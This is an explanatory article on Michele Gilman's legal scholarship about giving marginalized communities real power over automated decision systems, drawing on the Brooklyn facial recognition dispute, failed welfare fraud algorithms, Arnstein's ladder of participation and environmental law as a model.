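# Michele Gilman on public participation by marginalized communities in AI governance

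## Gilman's work and the people left out of decisions about data systems

Michele Gilman is a law professor at the University of Baltimore who studies how the collection and analysis of personal data affect poor people. Gilman argues that the people a data system is most likely to harm should have real influence over its design and use, and that the law should guarantee that influence. Gilman makes this argument most fully in the article "Beyond Window Dressing" (2022) and the policy brief "Democratizing AI" (2023). Both grew out of earlier work on the harm these systems do, which Gilman has continued.

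Much of that work starts from legal practice. Since 2004, Gilman has directed the University of Baltimore's Civil Advocacy Clinic, where law students represent low-income clients in housing, benefits, consumer and employment cases. Gilman also teaches administrative law, which governs how government agencies make decisions. The university lists a 2019–2020 fellowship at Data & Society, a research institute in New York, and a term as a program chair of the 2026 FAccT conference, a computer science meeting on fairness, accountability and transparency. From July to September 2026, Gilman was a fellow at the Center for Advanced Internet Studies (CAIS) in Bochum, Germany. In *The Impact of Technology Regulation on Low-Income Communities*, CAIS describes the fellowship project as a comparison of how US and EU technology law affects poor people, focusing on Germany and the Netherlands. The project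 draws on statutes, court decisions and interviews with lawyers, academics and civil society groups.

### Automated decisions, and procedures for reviewing them

An automated decision-making system is software that makes or shapes decisions about people. In *Poverty Lawgorithms*, a guide for lawyers with poor clients, Gilman (2020) gives examples that range from fixed rules to machine learning. A food stamp calculator applies rules that a programmer wrote beforehand. Some benefit fraud detectors use machine learning, which searches a large set of past records for correlations and uses them to predict behavior.

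In public benefits, states use such software to decide who is eligible and to look for fraud. Mistakes often enter when programmers turn regulations into code. In Colorado, programmers got at least nine hundred state requirements wrong over three years, and the errors led to hundreds of thousands of bad decisions, including denials of health care to pregnant women. In housing, screening companies reduce an applicant's court, criminal and credit records to a score. The landlord typically sees the score without the reasons for it, and an eviction case may count against an applicant who won it. At work, employers use software to sort job applicants and monitor staff.

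Gilman calls a society "datafied" when governments and businesses constantly harvest, analyze and sell personal data. The people affected seldom know this is happening, and neither do their lawyers. In an informal national survey of legal services staff that Gilman reports, nobody thought that benefits applications "very frequently" involved automated systems, and 45 percent were unsure whether their own clients had faced one. Gilman puts the true rate of automated eligibility decisions at close to 100 percent, because every state uses the software.

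Gilman's proposals for opening these systems to the public borrow from existing procedures in American government. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, a federal agency must prepare an environmental impact statement, which studies likely effects, before any major action that may significantly affect the environment. An algorithmic impact assessment similarly studies a software system's likely effects on people, preferably before anyone uses it. In notice-and-comment rulemaking, an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments from the public and answers the significant ones before the rule becomes final. An agency that changes its eligibility standards by installing an algorithm may be making a rule without notice, and Gilman cites a 2017 Arkansas Supreme Court decision on this point.

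### Atlantic Plaza Towers

An early example in Gilman's writing on participation is a dispute over facial recognition at Atlantic Plaza Towers, a complex of about 700 rent-stabilized apartments in Brownsville, Brooklyn. In July 2018 its landlord, Nelson Management Group, asked the state for permission to replace the tenants' key fobs with a facial recognition system called StoneLock. Landlords of rent-stabilized apartments in New York must apply to the state's Homes and Community Renewal agency before making big changes, as CityLab (2019) explained. Nelson did not need the tenants' permission and did not tell them about the application. According to *Brooklyn Tenants File Legal Opposition to Landlord's Application to Install Facial Recognition* (2019), from Legal Services NYC, whose lawyers represented the tenants, they found out that autumn from a letter the agency sent.

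Hundreds of tenants filed an objection with the agency in January 2019, as Gothamist reported in *Brooklyn Landlord Wants To Install Facial Recognition Tech At Rent-Stabilized Complex* (2019). In February, the company sent a security representative to the building to explain the system's benefits. By the tenants' account, the representative could not tell them who would have access to their data, how accurate the system was, or why the building needed it, and confirmed only that it would make sure the "right people" came in. This limited consultation came seven months after the application, and nothing in the tenants' account suggests that the company offered them a choice.

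Their formal complaint, filed at the end of April, joined the objections of 134 residents. It made four main arguments:

- **Need.** The buildings already had a guard, key fobs and round-the-clock cameras, and the landlord had not named a single security problem that the new system would solve.
- **Accuracy.** About 90 percent of the tenants were people of color and 80 percent were women, the groups on whom studies had found such systems least reliable. An error could lock someone out of their home.
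- **Privacy.** When the agency approved key fobs in other buildings, it had barred landlords from keeping confidential personal information in the fob records. A face scanner cannot work without such information.
- **Lease terms.** Rent-stabilized tenants have a right to renew on the same terms, and handing over biometric data would be a new term.

Tenants also suspected that the landlord wanted to attract richer residents. They already felt watched enough. They said the building manager slipped photographs under their doors as evidence of rule-breaking, including pictures of neighbors discussing the application.

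The landlord maintained that its only aim was security. In November 2019, the company's president, Robert Nelson, came unannounced to a town hall where tenants were meeting representatives of elected officials, and told the tenants the plan was off. The Real Deal (2019) reported the news that week. The next day, Gothamist reported, Nelson said the company would withdraw its application and thanked residents for their feedback. The dispute therefore ended without a ruling on whether a landlord may demand a face scan. One tenant, Fabian Rogers, called the outcome a "great half step", and by January 2020 the tenants had written a guest post for the research institute AI Now calling for a moratorium on all residential use of the technology.

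*Voices of the Poor Must Be Heard in the Data Privacy Debate* (2019), Gilman's commentary for the legal news site JURIST, appeared before anyone knew the outcome of the Brooklyn tenants' opposition to facial recognition. Gilman wrote that most Americans regard the technology as a fair trade for safety, but the tenants did not, because poor communities have long known surveillance as a means of control. Gilman cited the welfare rights movement, in which mothers organized against investigators who went through their closets and trash. If legislators hear only from people without that experience, Gilman argued, they will write laws that make privacy "a luxury for the rich". Gilman conceded that participation is hard to bring about because many of the harms are invisible, the technology is complex, and people may lack time, transportation or childcare. But the tenants had shown that affected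 people can understand these systems and argue about them, and Gilman concluded that lawmakers should rely less on "experts" and create more places where such people can speak.

The case is good evidence of the tenants' competence. Their objections were specific and legally grounded, and prominent AI researchers wrote in support. It is much weaker evidence that inviting people to participate changes what gets built, since nobody invited these tenants. They won by opposing the system, with free lawyers, press coverage, sympathetic politicians and a state agency whose permission the landlord needed. Tenants elsewhere have objected and lost. Erin McElroy's *Automating Gentrification in Times of Crisis* (2023) describes Knickerbocker Village, a complex of 1,600 apartments in Manhattan that has had facial recognition since 2013. Residents there have campaigned against it for similar reasons but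 have not got it removed. The two cases differ in many ways, but the Brooklyn tenants had the advantage of fighting a system that was not yet installed.

### From the lawyer's guide to the privacy article

The commentary also called for laws that include "processes for ongoing dialogue", which would last longer than a hearing. Gilman's model was European. Gilman (2019), in *Why Data Privacy is a Matter of Economic Justice*, had already praised the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) for requiring public participation in the data policies of large companies. That reading is generous, because Article 35(9) requires an organization assessing a risky use of data to seek the views of the people affected, or of their representatives, only "where appropriate".

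*Poverty Lawgorithms*, published the following year, is more practical. Most of it tells lawyers how to recognize an automated decision and contest it by demanding the notice and explanation that due process requires, using open records laws, and resisting vendors' claims that their software is a trade secret. But Gilman also wants poverty lawyers and their clients involved when an agency buys a system, and gives an example of what they can contribute. When Pennsylvania was replacing its unemployment insurance software, a vendor proposed to flag possible fraud whenever an applicant picked the wrong employer from a drop-down menu. Applicants could have been charged with fraud for an honest mistake, because, as a legal aid lawyer in the stakeholder group named Julia Simon-Mishel pointed out, many workers know their employer only by its trade name, not its registered name.

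"Stakeholder input makes a difference," Gilman concludes. The anecdote shows how it could, because a person who knows claimants' lives spots an error that a programmer would miss, while it is still easy to fix. But it is only one anecdote, and Gilman does not report what the vendor did next. The person who spotted the error was also a claimants' lawyer rather than a claimant.

Gilman turned the European comparison into a law review article the same year, *Five Privacy Principles (from the GDPR) the United States Should Adopt* (2020), which treats privacy law as a matter of economic security. Companies use digital profiles to target poor people with predatory loans, and algorithms shut the same people out of jobs, housing and credit. Agencies that ration services by algorithm leave thousands without support "and not knowing why". A lawyer can contest such decisions one at a time, but here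 Gilman proposes legislation. The fellowship in Bochum covered the same comparison six years later.

### Welfare fraud algorithms

Gilman's latest account of the harm, *Code and Consequences* (*Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, spring 2026), examines software that governments use to find fraud among people who receive benefits, with three systems that failed on a large scale as case studies.

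Michigan's came first, in 2013, when the state's unemployment agency installed a $47 million system called MiDAS and laid off about a third of its staff. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with other records, and one of its methods was to spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter. Someone who earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a thirteen-week quarter and then lost the job would appear to have earned about $460 every week, so a truthful report of no income in week ten would look false. The system then posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account, which the claimant might not have opened for years, and automatically recorded fraud if it received no reply within ten days. The state demanded repayment with penalties of up to four times the benefits.

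Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan accused more than 40,000 people in this way. A later review of some 22,000 of the determinations found no fraud in 93 percent. The number of bankruptcies is less certain. Gilman gives it once as more than a thousand and once as over 11,000, citing different press reports.

In the Netherlands, the tax authority used an algorithm that treated low income and dual nationality as signs of risk in childcare benefit claims. It accused as many as 30,000 parents. More than 1,600 children went into foster care, and the government resigned over this in January 2021. Australia's "robodebt" scheme averaged incomes much as Michigan's system did, and the government sent debt notices to about 526,000 people between 2016 and 2020. In all three countries, the accused had to prove their innocence, usually without learning the basis for the accusation.

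Gilman puts much of the blame on private vendors, which promise governments accuracy and savings, shield their methods as trade secrets and rarely pay when their products fail. In 2024, claimants who had sued three of the contractors behind MiDAS settled with one for $120,000 and another for $60,000. The state agreed to pay $20 million in a separate class action. Michigan had hired another contractor, Deloitte, in 2023 to build a replacement, which by mid-2025 was a year late and $20 million over budget.

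Gilman acknowledges fraud in unemployment benefits, which federal auditors estimate at $100 billion to $135 billion during the pandemic. But Gilman argues that organized criminals using stolen identities took most of that money, and that software designed to look for fraud among ordinary claimants is a poor way to catch them.

The three failures are only indirect evidence about participation, since none of these governments tried it and Gilman has no comparison system that affected people helped design. Still, some of the errors were the kind claimants would have caught. Gilman quotes three Australian academics who said the flaw in averaging incomes was obvious to "anyone who has ever worked a casual job". But Michigan's history suggests that pointing out a flaw may not be enough. By 2014 the accumulating cases had given the agency ample warning, and administrative judges were openly scathing.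 The agency carried on until 2015, when it faced federal pressure, a class action and heavy press coverage.

The article ends with eight remedies, meant to replace a presumption of fraud with one of support:

1. Stop calling errors fraud unless a human adjudicator has found intent.
2. Simplify applications and eligibility rules.
3. Draft benefit rules in a form that computers can apply directly.
4. Test systems before anyone uses them on claimants.
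5. Publish error rates, and fine vendors for false accusations.
6. Write binding standards for accuracy, non-discrimination, transparency and security.
7. Bring the public into the governance of AI.
8. Leave decisions about possible overpayments to trained humans.

Participation is the seventh of Gilman's eight proposals and takes up less than two pages of a 91-page article. It also appears in one sentence of the sixth, where Gilman wants affected people, community organizations and advocates to have input into the standards. Gilman argues for participation here mostly on grounds of accuracy. For example, some states treat several unemployment claims from one address as a warning sign, although some families live three generations to a household and some homeless people give a shelter as their address. Claimants and the people who serve them could point this out before the rule was coded.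 Gilman also gives a democratic reason, which is that how many false accusations to tolerate for each real fraud caught is a policy choice the public should debate openly. But in these pages Gilman does not propose giving claimants a vote or a veto, or requiring agencies to respond to what claimants tell them. The only funding Gilman calls for there is for the technology and the staff who oversee it. A footnote cites "Beyond Window Dressing", among other works, on how participation should work.

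## Token consultation and meaningful participation

In *Democratizing AI*, Gilman defines public participation as measures that give the people most likely to be affected by a system influence over its design and deployment, "including decision-making power". This is narrower than the usage of officials and companies, who call many things participation, from a public meeting to a seat on a board. Consultation is window dressing when the people most likely to be affected have no real power to change the outcome. Policymakers may use such consultation to win approval for a policy they have already chosen.

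The clearest test of "meaningful" participation comes from Jaime Lee's article *Can You Hear Me Now?* (2013), which Gilman cites. Lee calls participation meaningful when what people say significantly influences the outcome, and "cosmetic" when officials ask for their views and nothing changes. Lee and Gilman teach at the same law school and cite each other, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

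The two tests can give different answers because Gilman's concerns the power people hold beforehand, while Lee's concerns the effect they have. A tenant with one of five votes on a board has some decision-making power but may still lose every vote. An official may adopt a good suggestion from someone with no power. Lee admits that nobody can say exactly where participation becomes meaningful.

Large technology companies have taken on advisory councils and outside consultants. Gilman writes, "This is not public participation," because whatever they do for a product, they do not empower the communities it affects. This exclusion fits councils that can only advise, but it is a little too sweeping, since a council drawn from affected communities that could block a product's release would meet Gilman's own definition.

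### Arnstein's ladder

Complaints about token consultation are much older than the debate over AI. Sherry Arnstein had been the chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a federal program to rebuild poor urban neighborhoods. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), she sorted what such programs called participation into eight rungs by how much power residents had over the result.

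| Rung | What happens | Arnstein's category |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Residents manage the program | Citizen power |
| 7. Delegated power | Residents hold most of the decision-making seats | Citizen power |
| 6. Partnership | Residents negotiate and trade concessions with officials | Citizen power |
| 5. Placation | Residents advise, but officials keep the right to decide | Tokenism |
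| 4. Consultation | Officials collect opinions through surveys, meetings and hearings | Tokenism |
| 3. Informing | Officials tell residents what is planned | Tokenism |
| 2. Therapy | Officials try to "cure" residents of their supposed failings | Nonparticipation |
| 1. Manipulation | Residents sit on rubber-stamp committees | Nonparticipation |

At a Model Cities meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, residents considered a plan for six playgrounds in a neighborhood that was half Black and half white. The plan put four in the white district. When Black representatives objected, a city official responded with a long technical explanation of land costs that most residents clearly could not follow, and the residents endorsed the plan. Federal observers at the meeting knew that fairer options existed. Arnstein classifies this as informing, and a software vendor could easily do the same.

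Arnstein wrote that consultation on its own is "just a window-dressing ritual". In New Haven, Connecticut, officials held a meeting on a grant proposal that residents had no part in drafting, and asked for a show of hands for and against components such as a health clinic. The residents had seen this kind of consultation before, and they went on to demand control of the program.

But Arnstein's next example is a consultation that worked. Planners in Denver assumed that poor residents needed consumer education, because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave credit and advice and were often the only people nearby who would cash a paycheck. The planners dropped the education program and agreed to create credit institutions instead. By Lee's test this was meaningful participation, although the residents had no power to insist on it. Arnstein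 argues that consultation offers no assurance that officials will listen.

Arnstein called the ladder a simplification and said that real programs might need 150 rungs. The ladder treats residents and officials as two uniform groups, though people within each group differ. The same practice can also belong on different rungs depending on the motive. For example, a mayor may hire poor residents for their skills or to keep them quiet.

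Gilman (2020) used the ladder and the phrase "window dressing" in the article on European privacy law. Gilman added that in empirical studies the public has the most effect when people deliberate with decision-makers, and less when they testify at a hearing or send a written comment.

### The argument of "Beyond Window Dressing"

By 2022 many people were calling for public participation in automated decisions, but few had said how it should work. "Beyond Window Dressing" looks for an answer in existing American law. Its argument has four premises:

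1. The people who bear most of the harm from data systems know things that designers do not, and they have a democratic claim to a say.
2. Lawmakers have decades of experience to draw on, because environmental, land use and anti-poverty statutes already require participation.
3. Participation without power, on that record, leaves people distrustful and alienated.
4. Participation is most likely to work where binding law requires it, where decision-makers are open and value what the public knows, and where communities have the resources to take part.

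Gilman concludes that new laws on algorithmic impact assessments and audits should include the conditions from the last premise. Gilman writes that meaningful participation is extremely hard to achieve and uses the old statutes' failures as evidence of what to avoid, so the argument does not depend on those statutes having worked well.

### Knowledge and the democratic claim

Gilman gives three reasons why AI in particular needs outsiders' knowledge. The data often carries past discrimination into new decisions, many systems produce results that nobody can easily explain or challenge, and developers often do not know the circumstances in which their systems will be used. One of Gilman's examples is Joe Clark, who lost a food service job in the pandemic and applied for unemployment insurance. The state required applicants to upload identity documents through a website that did not fully work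 on a smartphone, which is how a third of low-income people get online. The instructions were confusing, the site kept locking up, and the agency had no staff to help.

Gilman says that testing the website with users could have prevented this, and she is probably right. But a user test is consultation. An agency that only wants to find errors can ask people what goes wrong and still make every decision itself, as the planners did in Denver. The argument from knowledge supports sharing power only if agencies tend to ignore what they hear. Michigan's unemployment agency did ignore warnings about its fraud software, but those warnings did not come from consulting claimants.

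The case for giving participants power therefore rests more on democratic principles. Gilman appeals to political equality and popular sovereignty, and to the dignity and political skill that people gain by taking part. People are also more likely to trust a process they understand and have helped shape. Gilman adds that technical decisions involve value judgments, on which engineers have no special authority.

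The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich disputes much of this in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), which opposes the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that the call rests on weak grounds, because it does not answer a real need for legitimation, and that broad participation duplicates existing governance. He also argues that broad participation takes so much time and effort that it produces injustices of its own, that it is morally shortsighted, and that it is the wrong kind of response to the injustices that prompted the call. He would rather improve the democratic quality of the administrative and executive side of government.

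The objection about legitimation is weak against Gilman's main cases. A state that cuts off someone's income and accuses them of fraud is using public power, and it owes that person a justification whether a clerk or a program made the decision. On duplication, Michigan already had courts and a legislature, and they did not prevent the false accusations. A defender of Himmelreich could answer that Michigan needed better court remedies and administration, not another forum. Gilman would agree with at least part of that, since she wants agencies to open up their rulemaking.

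Himmelreich's argument about breadth is stronger. Gilman's definition covers only the people a system is most likely to affect, which is manageable for a benefits program. But the brief also lists social media, elections and large language models among the critical uses, and those affect nearly everyone. In those cases, "the people most affected" are too many to meet with a designer, and the burden of participation becomes a serious objection.

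### What happened when the law required participation

The War on Poverty was the boldest American experiment in participation. In 1964 Congress required "maximum feasible participation" by poor people in the federally funded agencies that ran local antipoverty programs. Five years later, Arnstein judged that most of the roughly 1,000 community action programs offered participation without redistributing any power. Lee reports that later scholars were also disappointed, because poor people did not gain the sustained influence many had hoped for. But Lee also quotes Wendy Bach, who has written on the period and credits the program with helping communities direct resources to their needs, build organizations and develop political leaders.

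Land use law provides for open meetings and citizen advisory panels. Lee writes that cities have still overwhelmingly sacrificed poor neighborhoods to urban renewal and gentrification. Bezdek (2013), in *Citizen Engagement in the Shrinking City*, applies Arnstein's ladder to the redevelopment of American cities. Cities and developers justify public subsidies by promising jobs and tax revenue, but Bezdek argues that the minimal participation the law now requires is too little to bring poor residents a noticeable share of those benefits.

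Lee's main example of success is Cincinnati, where three days of violent protest followed a police killing in 2001, the fifteenth killing of an African American by city police in six years. A federal judge encouraged the parties to a lawsuit to negotiate police reform instead of going to trial. The city, the American Civil Liberties Union and a local organization representing African Americans brought in the police union, and more than 3,500 people took part through meetings, surveys and small discussions. The settlement set up continuing checks, including analysis of traffic stops for racial bias and surveys of people the police had stopped or arrested. Lee also cites studies of workplace safety that report almost 50 percent fewer incidents where similar methods were used.

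Cincinnati is a better precedent for Gilman than an ordinary hearing because a pending lawsuit gave the weaker side bargaining power. Lee compares participation to a business deal, in which the parties must want the same broad result and recognize what each contributes before terms are worth discussing. A court can push powerful parties toward those conditions. Lee concludes that if nobody can do this, it is probably better to reject participation and use another method.

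Lee has this reservation because a cosmetic process takes poor people's time and money away from other ways of seeking reform and can make the result harder to challenge. Some lawyers for social causes fear that taking part will prevent them from suing over the outcome. Officials can also say that they consulted everyone. The Brooklyn tenants who fought facial recognition had a formal objection before a state agency, which probably helped them more than a seat on a landlord's committee would have.

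The evidence that empty consultation breeds distrust is mostly testimony. One woman told a researcher in the 1960s that "Nothing ever happens with those damned questions", except that the interviewer got paid and her washing did not get done. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, reports that low-income people, people of color and English learners say agencies collect comments to "check a box". In one study it cites, environmental justice leaders, legal advocates and English learners read official notices about environmental rules and found them too technical and biased toward industry, with no explanation of how or why to respond. None of these accounts includes a measure of trust before and after a consultation, so they cannot show how much of the distrust already existed. In New Haven, distrust also made residents more active by leading them to demand control.

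A legal duty to seek public participation may help, but it can achieve very little if it is badly written. Federal law requires home care workers paid by Medicaid to record their hours and location with an electronic system, often a phone app. It also requires states to seek "stakeholder input" when they adopt a system, but does not define the term. According to Gilman, labor and disability advocates had no part in the decisions. One worker, Nancy Morrell, who cares full-time for a disabled sister, could not get into the app for several weeks and was paid late. The app also required Morrell to clock in and out up to four times a day. The law required participation but the people affected were still left out, so Gilman wants a statute to define what counts as participation.

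Lee's *Turning Participation Into Power* describes a more demanding law, which Baltimore adopted to shift power from its water utility to the customers. Participation must be easy, for example by letting representatives speak for customers or by using billing disputes to inform policy. Customers' views must carry significant weight and be protected from interference by the utility, and there must be consequences if participation changes nothing. Lee offers the scheme as a possible blueprint for other local institutions, and it directly addresses the weakness of Arnstein's fourth rung. The law was still new when Lee wrote, so Lee's account is not yet evidence of what such a law achieves.

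### The evidence from environmental law

Gilman's preferred model for public participation is environmental law. In Gilman's view, privacy and the environment are closely alike: companies profit by using up something the public values, industry may gain influence over its regulators, and the loss is hard to reverse. Agencies have also had half a century of practice with public participation under NEPA, the 1969 environmental statute.

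In the 2023 brief, Gilman claims that the openness and public input required for environmental impact statements can improve environmental outcomes. Gilman quotes a 2008 National Academies review, edited by Thomas Dietz and Paul Stern, according to which participation is "on average" associated with better results in quality, legitimacy and capacity. These criteria mainly describe decision-making. Quality is how well a decision accounts for people's values, the available options and the best knowledge. Legitimacy is whether the parties see the process as fair, competent and lawful, and capacity is whether officials and the public come away better informed and more able to take part next time. The review's conclusion about the environment itself was more cautious, that participation can lead to better results when agencies do it well.

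The review is good evidence that participation does not usually make decisions worse. It is weaker evidence that participation improves them, because a capable agency is likely both to run better meetings and to make better decisions. An average across environmental decisions is also weak evidence about whether poor people in particular gained influence.

Citing other work, Gilman also says that NEPA can lead agencies to abandon projects likely to arouse public disapproval, and that technical advisers for affected communities improve both public confidence and decisions. The second claim supports the premise about resources. Gilman adds that none of these benefits is automatic and that they depend on the quality of the process.

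### Who turns up, and what they stop

Whether an abandoned project counts as a success depends on the project. Lemar (2021), in *Overparticipation*, argues that public participation in land use has failed to serve its stated goals and impedes affordable housing in both cities and suburbs. *Leveling the Field* (2022), California YIMBY's summary of the article, reports that the present system does more harm than good, and singles out the requirement for public participation when a city approves an individual development. California YIMBY campaigns for more housing, so it is not neutral. But the objection is serious for Gilman, because hearings that block cheap apartments often hurt the people Gilman wants to empower.

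Gilman concedes that people who attend public hearings tend to have more money and education, while those with odd hours, several jobs or children to look after stay away. Bezdek finds the same gap in political activity generally, both online and offline. Gilman takes this as a reason to redesign participation, with outreach and practical help for people who would otherwise be absent. Lemar also wants a new design, but one that balances public input against legal standards and expertise. Gilman and Lemar agree that the ordinary hearing works poorly, but they disagree about whether the public should have more power in its replacement.

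Benefits software is in one way an easier case than housing, because wealthy homeowners have little reason to attend a meeting about unemployment claims and the people with the most at stake are claimants. But in technology policy, the well-resourced participants are companies. Gilman notes that industry representatives had given most of the testimony on federal privacy bills, and only a few consumer groups had testified. An open invitation to comment on AI could therefore favor vendors, as zoning hearings favor wealthy homeowners.

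Delay would have spared thousands of people a false accusation from a program like Michigan's, but it would hurt the same claimants if the software paid valid claims faster. Nearly all of Gilman's examples are harmful systems, which makes delay look less harmful than it would be across all the systems an agency might want to install.

### NEPA after 2025

In 2025 the federal government dismantled much of what Gilman had held up as a model. Most of the detailed duties to involve the public came from regulations that the White House Council on Environmental Quality wrote in 1978, rather than from NEPA itself. The regulations required agencies to publish a draft impact statement, invite comments on it and respond to them in the final version. On an order from President Trump, the council withdrew them, effective April 2025. Agencies now follow their own procedures, and several have made public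 comment on a draft optional. NEPA still requires impact statements, and since a 2023 amendment it has required agencies to ask for public comment when they announce that they are preparing one.

Trump also revoked the 1994 executive order that required federal agencies to address environmental harm to minority and low-income groups. The brief had relied on that order as the part of the model that focused on marginalized communities.

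Then in May 2025 the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah. An appeals court had faulted the impact statement for not fully examining the additional drilling and refining the line would bring. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. It held that the agency did not have to study the effects of separate projects, that judges must defer substantially to agencies on what an impact statement covers, and that a flaw in the statement does not necessarily invalidate the approval. The majority blamed overly strict judicial review for slowing or blocking many projects.

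None of this changes what happened under NEPA before 2025, so the older studies keep whatever value they had. But it weakens the claim that binding rules give participation continuity, which is one of Gilman's reasons for preferring them. The 1978 regulations were binding and lasted 47 years, but one administration could remove them in a few months. A legislature that wanted participation in AI to last would have to write the details into the statute, as Gilman's proposal would, and specify what a court should do when an agency ignores them. *Seven County* shows that a procedural duty may have little effect once judges defer to the agency.

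NEPA was a modest model for Gilman to use, since she defines participation to include decision-making power. Even at its strongest, the law required agencies to listen to objections and reply to them, but left them free to proceed. Apart from the duty to reply, this is consultation on Arnstein's ladder.

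## Eight principles for designing participation, and the problem of scale

In "Democratizing AI," Gilman sets out eight principles for the government agencies and companies that adopt AI systems. The principles require more of an organization than NEPA did. Seven describe how to run participation so that it affects the result, and the eighth is that binding law should require participation.

### The first seven principles

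The first principle is to involve the public at every stage, from the decision whether to adopt a system through procurement, data collection, model training, deployment and monitoring. Once officials have chosen a system, outsiders can rarely change their minds, and participation becomes token. Starting early helps only if refusal is an option. Gilman suggests that the Brooklyn dispute over facial recognition might never have involved lawyers if the landlord had consulted the tenants beforehand. But the tenants did not want any version of the system, so consulting them would have settled the matter only if the landlord had been willing to give it up.

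The second principle, equity, is meant to prevent hearings that only well-off people attend. Organizers should meet when working people are free, in places they can reach, and pay for transportation, food and childcare where necessary. They should provide interpreters and disability access, write plainly, and make sure people who take part online have the equipment and skills they need. Gilman also wants organizers to plan how they will find and approach community groups, because announcing a meeting is not enough to bring people in.

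People who do come may not be able to follow the discussion, as happened in Providence when a city official explained land costs. The third principle is to provide training and technical advice while treating residents as experts on their own needs and the risks they face. Gilman thinks people don't need to know how to build an algorithm to have an opinion on whether it should affect their lives. Training can conflict with treating residents as experts. If the agency that wants the software also runs the training, people may learn to ask only the questions the agency is ready to answer.

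The fourth principle is to budget for participation. Gilman wants every project to have a budget line for trained staff, participation activities and research on who lives in the affected communities. The organization must also commit to acting on the results and sharing power. Otherwise, participation becomes "just a paperwork exercise", in the words of a 2022 US Department of Transportation guide that Gilman quotes.

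Under the fifth principle, an organization states at the start what the participation is for and which decisions the public can change, and lets the public help set those goals. This keeps people from discovering afterwards that the important decision was never open. But an agency could honestly state that it will discuss only the wording of a web page, and that process would improve only if the agency were willing to share power.

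The sixth principle is to choose methods that suit the purpose, ideally together with the community. A survey can collect the views of a large group. In a citizen jury, experts spend several days teaching a small group about an issue, and the group then deliberates, votes and makes recommendations. Gilman concedes that intensive methods, which generally do more to shape outcomes, include fewer people and can shut others out. Drawing on Thomas Beierle and Jerry Cayford's work on environmental decisions, Gilman recommends making representatives answerable to a wider group, combining several methods, and using technology to let large groups deliberate.

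These measures reduce the problem but don't remove it. A jury on unemployment software could question officials for a week and still leave out nearly every claimant in the state. A survey afterwards would let the other claimants comment on the jury's conclusions, but they would not have had the jurors' week of learning.

The seventh principle is measurement. The organization should evaluate whether its participation worked, using criteria that the public helps to choose, so that it does not mistake a useless process for a success and keep repeating it. Attendance at meetings, for example, is a poor criterion because it can rise even if officials ignore everyone who comes.

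### Electronic visit verification

Electronic visit verification is the tracking app that locked out Nancy Morrell, the home care worker paid by Medicaid, and flagged many shifts for no apparent reason. Gilman writes that such glitches are common. In many states, the app uses geofencing, which draws a virtual boundary around the client's home and makes clients and caregivers feel as if they are under house arrest. Gilman concludes that, without meaningful participation, the system does not account for the daily needs of workers and clients, and it harms the quality of care.

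Most of the principles plainly apply to the app, though Gilman does not check it against them one by one. Federal law already required electronic verification, so when a state asked for input, workers and clients could no longer argue for paper timesheets. The first principle would have required Congress to hear from them while it was writing the law. States still had choices to make, presumably including whether to use geofencing, since Gilman reports it in many states but not all. People with a real say could have opposed it before their state signed a contract.

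Clear goals might have helped most. The statute left "stakeholder input" undefined, when it could have named care workers and disabled clients as the stakeholders and listed the features they could change. Equity would have mattered too, because someone who looks after a sister seven days a week cannot go to a hearing unless another person takes over. The state would have had to pay for replacement care or bring the discussion to the workers.

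A trial alone could have exposed some of the problems. A few dozen workers using the app for two weeks would probably have run into the login failures and complained about the constant clocking in and out. If the state had then tracked late paychecks and wrongly flagged shifts, which workers would surely have chosen as measures, it would have known quickly that the system was failing. But geofencing was working as its designers intended, and testing can't show whether checking a worker's location is worth the intrusion. Participation, as Gilman defines it, would give workers and clients a part in that decision. It is unclear what they would have decided, since Gilman has no example of a state that involved them properly.

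### Participation at the scale of commercial AI

A state can find its Medicaid care workers because it pays them, but a company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users has no list of everyone it affects. *Participation versus scale* (Young, Ehsan and colleagues, 2024), which Gilman and six co-authors published in *First Monday*, addresses this problem. It compares how communities take part in local projects with how companies build AI for mass use, and draws on case studies to argue that the two can be reconciled. The article is a conceptual analysis and does not measure how well participation works.

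It identifies three tensions. Companies tend to develop AI centrally, whereas community projects distribute the work. Companies deal with "calculable" publics, which they can define and count from data, such as users of a certain age and country. The publics in community projects identify themselves, as the Brooklyn tenants did when they organized. Finally, companies tend to value public input as a means to a better product, while the participatory tradition also values it for its own sake.

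Young and colleagues argue that none of these tensions is inevitable. They use "scale" to mean both a system's size and the investment needed to extend it from one setting to another. Commercial AI reached its present scale through heavy investment, and their case studies describe investments that supported participation in the design and governance of AI. They recommend building infrastructure dedicated to the practical work of shifting power. For home care, this might mean a permanent, publicly funded body of workers and clients that any state could consult before buying software. Under Gilman's fourth principle, each project would budget for participation, but this body would continue after any single project ended.

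One weakness of the comparison with commercial investment is that companies paid to expand their products because they expected revenue, while participation that can delay or stop a product offers them little. Governments would probably have to pay for participation or make companies pay for it. Money also would not resolve the disagreement about what public input is for, since a company that only wants a better product will fund only the input that improves it.

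In *Participatory AI?* (2025), Young, the article's lead author, is more specific about where to begin and describes three traditions that handle scale differently. Participatory action research, used in fields such as social work and urban planning, shifts decisions to the people most affected and tends to produce small, custom-built systems. Participatory design began in the Scandinavian labor movements of the 1970s to empower workers, but now focuses more on improving products. This focus suits technology companies, but it often leaves out affected people who are not users and gives participants less chance to question whether the product should exist.

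The third tradition, deliberative democracy, uses random samples of the general public and reaches the most people. Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held forums with thousands of people from around the world on questions such as whether users should have romantic relationships with chatbots. Young objects that the results are often abstract and that the sample may dilute the concerns of those with the most at stake. In *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale*, Moats (2024) raises related doubts about OpenAI's public input project, "Democratic Inputs to AI". Moats questions the assumptions that participation should produce abstract principles, that people should agree on them, and that participants should be representative. Moats also suggests other forms of participation, perhaps not run by technology companies.

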